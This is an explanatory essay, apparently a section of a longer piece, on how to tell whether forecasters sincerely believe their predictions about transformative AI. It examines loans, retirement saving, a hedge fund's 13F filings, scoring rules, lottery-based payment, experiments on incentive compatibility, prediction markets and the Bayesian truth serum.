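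Lenders also limit how much people can borrow. They look at income and collateral, so customers can't borrow more just because they expect to be dead before the loan is due. A researcher who rents a flat may be able to borrow only on credit cards, at rates near the bottom of the table. Greg Colbourn, who has bet on extinction twice, couldn't get a bank loan. A homeowner can borrow more cheaply, but may already have as large a mortgage as the bank allows, as may neighbours who never think about AI.

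The man also has to consider being wrong. The formula allows for lower spending, but not for losing his house or for what his children would think of him. He may not want luxuries if he believes he should spend the time trying to prevent the disaster. Caplan's evidence is that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively, but someone who borrows that much because he doesn't expect to repay has good reason to keep quiet about it.

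Large debts would be ambiguous even if he admitted to them, because the borrower might expect great wealth instead of extinction, as with Colbourn's bets. A reader of Strange Loop Canon pointed out that either expectation is a reason to stop saving and take out as many loans as possible.

### Retirement saving

Some people do say they have stopped saving for old age. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason and added that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw the money. Another reader of Strange Loop Canon had met people who proudly gave AGI as their reason for not saving. The reader was unsure how much to believe them,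 since people have always found excuses for not saving.

That doubt is fair. Suppose 40% of people with a certain age and income save nothing for retirement, compared with 60% of those who sincerely expect transformative AI soon. Someone who was 50% confident that a forecaster was sincere should then become only 60% confident after learning that the forecaster saves nothing. A change of habit is better evidence. If someone paid into a pension for ten years and stopped when their AI timelines shortened, laziness and a low salary are less likely explanations.

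People who expect AI to kill them or make them rich may be sincere even if they carry on saving. At a real return of 5%, $1,000 saved at 35 grows to about $4,300 at 65. If a saver thinks there is a 50% chance that she'll be dead or too rich to need the money, its expected value to her is half that, or $2,150, which is still more than twice what she put in. If her employer matches her contributions, as many do, the figure is back to $4,300. She might reasonably save less than she otherwise would, but she has no reason to stop.

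People who expect AI to take their jobs, like Omar the translator, might save more instead, so a belief in short timelines can lead people either to withdraw their retirement savings or to add to them.

### What a hedge fund has to disclose

Private savers seldom publish their accounts, but large investment managers in the United States have to disclose some of their holdings. A manager who controls at least $100 million of American-listed shares and similar securities must file Form 13F with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 45 days of the end of each quarter.

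The form leaves out much of what managers hold. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) tells them not to report short positions or subtract them from long ones. A fund that owns $100 million of Nvidia shares and has sold the same amount short would report a $100 million holding, though it would gain nothing if the price doubled. Managers also leave out shares that trade only on foreign exchanges and options they have written, meaning sold to someone else. Many managers will have to report short positions on a new form, but Toppan Merrill's *Navigating the new SEC Form SHO* (2024) gives February 2028 as the date of the first filings.

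Situational Awareness LP shows how misleading the public part can be. Its founder, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI would be able to automate most cognitive work by around 2027. He reportedly put nearly all his own money into the fund, so its positions should be better evidence of his views than most funds' positions are of their managers' views.

According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), his fund reported $13.68 billion of securities on March 31, 2026, of which $8.46 billion were puts, nearly all on chipmakers and other AI hardware companies. It also reported large holdings in companies that supply AI with electricity, storage and data centres, so Aschenbrenner, a famous believer in AI, had probably not become a sceptic. He more likely expected the boom to continue but thought chip shares had become too expensive,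 or wanted protection in case all AI shares fell together. Cowen says that short positions reveal a person's true beliefs, but puts are bets on share prices, and people can expect a great deal from AI while thinking that investors have overpaid for it.

The $8.46 billion also doesn't measure what the fund had at risk, because managers report an option at the value of the shares it covers. The Nvidia puts covered about 9 million shares worth $1.57 billion. If the puts cost $5 a share, the fund paid $45 million, and if they cost $20, it paid $180 million. The form doesn't give their cost, their expiry date or the price at which they let the fund sell the shares. The fund could also have written as many Nvidia puts as it bought, which might have cancelled most of the bet without changing the filing.

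The form omitted some of the most informative positions. The fund had sold software companies short, according to Patria.cz's *AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner byl po výrazných ztrátách nucen uzavřít všechny své*, citing CNBC. If Aschenbrenner expected AI to make software much cheaper to write, those short positions reflected his forecast more directly than the puts did. The form also left out his stake in Anthropic, which was still a private company.

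It also did not show how much the fund had borrowed. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), the fund held about four dollars in shares for every dollar of capital, so a 17% fall in those shares was enough to cause a 67% loss. The fund lost 67% in July 2026, when AI shares fell and its short positions also lost money. Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff* reports that it had to sell most of its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel to meet its lenders' demands.

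Two weeks after that sale, the fund filed its holdings for June 30. Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026) puts them at about $20.24 billion, more than half of it in the memory-chip companies SanDisk and Micron. Aschenbrenner had already lost most of this portfolio, so the filing did not show his current view of AI. *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026) reports that the next filing, for September 30, listed nine positions with a reported value of $1.58 billion.

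Between those two dates, the reported holdings shrank by 92%. In a letter to investors on November 24, Aschenbrenner blamed the decline on the way he had built the fund, and wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong. His forecasts for AI were as bold as ever, though the smaller holdings could suggest he had lost faith in it. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026) reports that the fund's more optimistic scenario projected annualized revenue of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic by the end of 2027.

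## How can a forecaster's probability be learned more reliably than from one bet?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's filings show part of what his fund held on a few dates, and readers have to guess the rest. Asking a forecaster directly can be more reliable if the questions leave less room for haggling, caution and showing off than a bet or a filing does.

### A menu of odds

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Priya says she would buy it at 30 cents or less, sell it at 45 cents or more, and do nothing in between. If she wants to make money, her credence is between 30% and 45%. A single bet would have given only one of those limits. Part of the gap may come from the bother of trading. If she trades only when she expects a profit of at least 5 cents, her credence is between 35% and 40%.

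Answers like these have no consequences for the forecaster, so the person asking may want to make them binding. Priya gets a list of ticket prices from 5 cents to 95 cents and writes "buy", "sell" or "neither" beside each. A random draw then picks one price, and she has to do what she wrote beside it. Understating what she would pay can't lower the price. If she pretends her limit is 20 cents, she may miss a ticket at 25 cents that she wanted. Remmelt Ellen guessed that an AI crash was 40% likely but first offered to bet at 11%. That was sensible bargaining, but doing the same on Priya's list would only have meant giving up good bets.

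The random draw also reduces the risk of adverse selection, because the price no longer depends on what the other side knows, though the other side may still have chosen the question. If Freddie deBoer had sent Scott Alexander such a list instead of an even-money challenge, Alexander could have turned down even money and still shown roughly what he believed.

### Scoring rules

A menu with enough options can reveal a forecaster's exact probability. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, starts with a choice between $100 if an event happens and $100 if it doesn't, which shows only whether someone thinks the event is more than 50% likely. If a third option pays $75 for certain, someone who believes the event is 70% likely will take it, since she values the two bets at $70 and $30. Her choice shows that her probability is between 25% and 75%. She would prefer a fourth option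 that pays $91 if the event happens and $51 if it doesn't, since it is worth $79 to her on average. That choice puts her probability between 60% and 85%, and each further option narrows the range.

With an option for every possible probability, the menu becomes a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the number she reports and what then happens. The best known is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If the most she can earn is $100 and she reports a probability q, she receives

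100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) dollars if the event happens, and 100 × (1 − q²) dollars if it doesn't.

Here is what someone who believes 70% can expect:

| Her report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average, if she believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 60% | $84 | $64 | $78 |
| 70% | $91 | $51 | $79 |
| 80% | $96 | $36 | $78 |
| 90% | $99 | $19 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $70 |

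She does best by reporting her true credence, 70%. A scoring rule is called proper if this holds whatever the true credence is. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If she received $1 for each percentage point she had put on the correct outcome, an honest 70% would earn her $58 on average and a report of 100% would earn her $70, so she would pretend to be certain.

The quadratic scoring rule gets a specific probability from the forecaster, whereas a single bet gives only an upper or lower bound, and it doesn't need anyone to take the other side of a bet. But it penalizes small misreports only slightly. If the maximum payment is $100, a forecaster who reports a probability ten percentage points away from their actual belief loses $1 on average.

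A proper rule can also fail when forecasters talk to each other. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four people whose honest forecasts are 30%, 60%, 70% and 80%. With a maximum payment of $1 each, honest reports earn them a total of $3.22 if the event happens and $2.42 if it doesn't. If they all agree to report their average, 60%, they earn $3.36 or $2.56, which is 14 cents more either way. Whoever is paying them can then no longer see that they disagreed.

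### Risk aversion, and three ways to correct for it

The quadratic rule relies on people caring only about their average payment. In the table, a report of 50% pays $75 whatever happens, while a report of 70% could pay only $51, so a cautious person might move her report towards 50%.

How far she shades it depends on the stakes. Suppose she has $10,000 and logarithmic utility. If the most she can earn is $100, she will report 69.9%, and nobody will notice. If the most she can earn is $100,000, she will report 63%. A sponsor who raises the payment to make her think harder therefore also gives her a stronger reason to shade the truth. (Someone who enjoys risk will shade the other way, towards 0 or 100%.)

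The first correction is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets. In the version that Hossain and Okui describe in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), a forecaster wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. If she reports 70% and the event happens, her squared error is 0.09, so she has a 91% chance of winning. If the event doesn't happen, her chance is 51%. These are the same figures as before, but they are now chances of winning. Since she either gets the prize or doesn't, her best strategy is to make winning as likely as possible, however cautious she is. Sandroni and Shmaya, in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (2013), treat this as a general principle for getting honest opinions from people whose attitude to risk is unknown. In their experiments, Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probability than under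 the ordinary quadratic rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found evidence that people paid this way behave as if they didn't mind risk.

Edi Karni's mechanism, published in 2009, uses simpler comparisons. The forecaster reports a probability, and a computer draws another at random. If the draw is below her report, she gets a bet that wins a prize if the event happens. If it is above, she gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with the probability drawn. Suppose she believes the event is 70% likely. If she reports 60% and the draw is 65%, she gets a 65% lottery ticket when she would have preferred the bet. If she reports 80% and the draw is 75%, she gets the bet when she would have preferred the ticket. Healy presents this as a list of 100 rows, each with a choice between the bet and a lottery ticket, and argues that it is better than the previous method. The forecaster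 only has to pick the option she prefers in each row, without combining her uncertainty about the event with the odds of a lottery.

The third approach leaves the payment alone and corrects the answers afterwards. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first had people report on events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls. If someone says 65% when the true chance is 70%, a later report of 65% for an event with an unknown probability probably means 70%. Their 93 participants reported 50% in about 15% of cases, though only 5% of the known probabilities were 50%. The correction works poorly for people who say 50% for everything from 40% to 60%, because the researcher can't tell which of those probabilities they mean.

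None of these methods reveals a forecaster's probability when the prize's value depends on the event. Nadia gives transformative AI a 50% chance but expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards. Under the quadratic rule with small stakes, her best report is 9%, the same figure that her bets imply. Lottery tickets and Karni's mechanism also lead her to report 9% if she receives the prize after the question settles, because it is worth less to her if transformative AI has arrived. Practice questions about dice wouldn't expose the problem, since a dollar is worth the same to her whichever number comes up.

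### What happens when people see the incentives?

Lottery payment looked like the best of these methods until researchers checked whether it made people honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, gave students at the University of Pittsburgh an almost trivial task. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had chosen the red one, say 2 in 10. The students then had to report that chance. There were ten rounds, about 60 students in each group, and an $8 prize. Everyone learned that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they knew:

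| What the students knew about the payment | Reports that differed from the stated chance |
|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% |
| The same, plus a short description of the rule | 24.5% |
| The exact chance of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% |
| The exact chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% |

Students who could see how the rule rewarded honesty gave nearly twice as many false reports as those who took it on trust. When the stated chance was not 50%, more than half of the fully informed group's reports were false, and most of those erred towards 50%.

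The students had understandable reasons for reporting falsely. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% can report 70% instead. Her chance of winning then rises by 15 points if the urn is blue and falls by only five if it is red. Overall, her chance of winning falls by one point, which many people will accept in return for a more even chance across the two outcomes. Other students may not have worked out the overall loss. The calculator reduced false reports, but they remained more common than among students who had seen no figures.

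Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for any belief. Most of them failed to choose the pair with the best chance of winning, so confusion about the question is an unlikely explanation. The ordinary quadratic rule had the same problem in a separate test, where 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the incentives and 25.6% were false when they didn't.

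Errors towards the middle can hide a real disagreement. In an earlier study, men had been more confident than women about winning an arithmetic contest. When Danz and colleagues repeated it without showing the incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. When the incentives were shown, the gap was four points, which could easily be chance. The students' reports moved about 29% of the way towards the middle when the stated chance was 20% or 80%. If AI forecasters did the same, an enthusiast who believed 80% and a sceptic who believed 20% would on average report 71% and 29%, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to about 42.

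Karni's mechanism also seems prone to false reports. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, tested a method of the same family and found that people made false reports more often when they saw the incentives, because they misunderstood the incentives. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon ran an online comparison of both kinds of payment with simply asking people. They found that the paid methods took longer, felt harder and were no more accurate on average, and that lottery payment produced systematically larger errors. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

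One method is to hide the scoring formula and tell people only that honesty pays. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "intimidation method" and cites an experiment in which it produced more accurate reports than proper scoring. But the method requires trust, and people who demand bets on AI usually do so because they have lost it.

These experiments also make unpaid answers look more reliable than they would be in the AI debate. A student has no reason to lie about an urn, so payment could hardly make her more honest and could easily confuse her. But an AI executive who is raising money has a reason to exaggerate, which remains if he is asked for a forecast without payment.

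Danz and colleagues suggest asking cruder questions with starker rewards, such as whether someone's credence is above or below 30%. That is a point in favour of using ordinary bets for AI forecasts. An onlooker may learn more from three offers at well-chosen odds than from a sophisticated formula meant to measure a credence to the nearest percentage point.

Paying employees of AI companies for forecasts about their own work requires extra care because, like a bet, it can change how they do that work. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, ask which questions about their own choices people can be paid to answer without changing those choices. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* finds that a desire for control causes another bias in methods like Karni's. People may prefer a bet on their own performance to a lottery with the same chance of paying, which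 makes them look more confident in themselves than they are.

### Does real money make forecasts better?

In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber, Justin Wolfers and two colleagues compared a real-money market with a play-money one on 208 American football games. Both predicted the results about equally well, and both beat nearly all of the roughly 2,000 people in a forecasting contest on the same games. In 2006, Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz found that real-money markets did significantly better than play-money ones on events outside sport. This may be because fans study football for fun but need to be paid to research subjects like interest rates. Many people also read about AI out of interest, which may be part of why Manifold, a play-money market, has done so well.

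Those studies measured accuracy. A single trader's position may still reflect something other than the trader's forecast, such as hedging in a real-money market or having fun in a play-money one.

Scored polls avoid some of the difficulties of bets and markets. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events over two years. Traders competed on their earnings, and the people in polls competed on their Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the combined figure away from 50%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasts about AI.

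The adjusted figure may not match any forecaster's opinion. If every member of a team says 70%, the adjustment might raise that to 80%, because each member has only part of the evidence. But a poll keeps every individual answer, so an onlooker can look up what one forecaster said last March instead of inferring it from her wealth and trades.

### Better evidence about AI forecasts

To test whether a forecaster means what they say about AGI in 2034, someone can ask them for probabilities on thirty yes-or-no questions that will be settled within two years. The questions should be ones that divide people with short and long timelines. With that many answers, a lucky guess or a badly worded question matters less, and the forecaster can't tailor the whole set to look bold without taking any risk.

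It takes many questions to judge a forecaster's record, though, and Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had only one. Suppose Ana gives each of a series of events a 70% chance, Ben gives each 50%, and 70% of them happen. Ana's average squared error will be about 0.21 and Ben's 0.25. They would need around 84 unrelated questions before the gap was twice its typical random error. They would need more if the questions were about AI, because one good or bad year for the technology can settle a dozen of those the same way.

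If a tournament rewards only the winner, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely may enter 95% to stand out from hundreds of others, even if the scoring rule is proper. Forecasters have less reason to exaggerate when the reward is a published average score over several years.

People who still want to bet can have a reliable third party hold both stakes and invest them until the bet settles. This removes the doubt about payment that affected Vasco Grilo's offer and most of the cost of tying up the money, but it can't ensure that the money will still be worth having by then.

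Bettors can also keep a bet private until it settles, which removes most of the publicity, but they may then reveal only the bets they win. Someone who makes ten secret bets at even money and wins five can publish only those five and appear to be an excellent forecaster. To prevent this, bettors can leave a dated copy of every bet with someone who will later publish them all. Even with a complete record, some of the private bets may be hedges.

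### When nobody will be there to check

Short-dated questions bear on a long-range forecast only through the forecaster's own account of how the two are connected. Ana gave an AI system a 90.5% chance of passing an exam by 2028. She also said that she would put transformative AI by 2035 at about 73% after a pass and 37% after a failure. Those three numbers imply her 70% for transformative AI. An onlooker can check that they fit together and that she changes her forecast when the result comes in. But by 2028 a scoring rule could have tested only the 90.5%, so a careful bluffer could invent the other two numbers.

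A payment that depends on whether humanity goes extinct gives everyone a reason to report a probability of zero. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a way to reward honest answers without waiting for the outcome. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether they put the probability of extinction from AI this century above 10%. If 40 say yes and the average prediction was 30, the people who said yes score well.

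This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. A researcher who privately fears extinction will expect that fear to be somewhat more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects "yes" to score better than "no", even if she thinks she is in a minority. The organisers can pay her the same week. Nadia could also answer honestly, because her reward wouldn't depend on whether AI arrives.

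The method works only if the other researchers also answer honestly. If the others all repeat what is respectable in their field, one honest dissenter may gain nothing. Few people can follow the scoring, so organisers usually assure respondents that honesty is in their interest, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* cites at least one study in which honest respondents didn't earn the most. Even when the method works, it rewards the researchers for reporting their beliefs about extinction, which could all be wrong.
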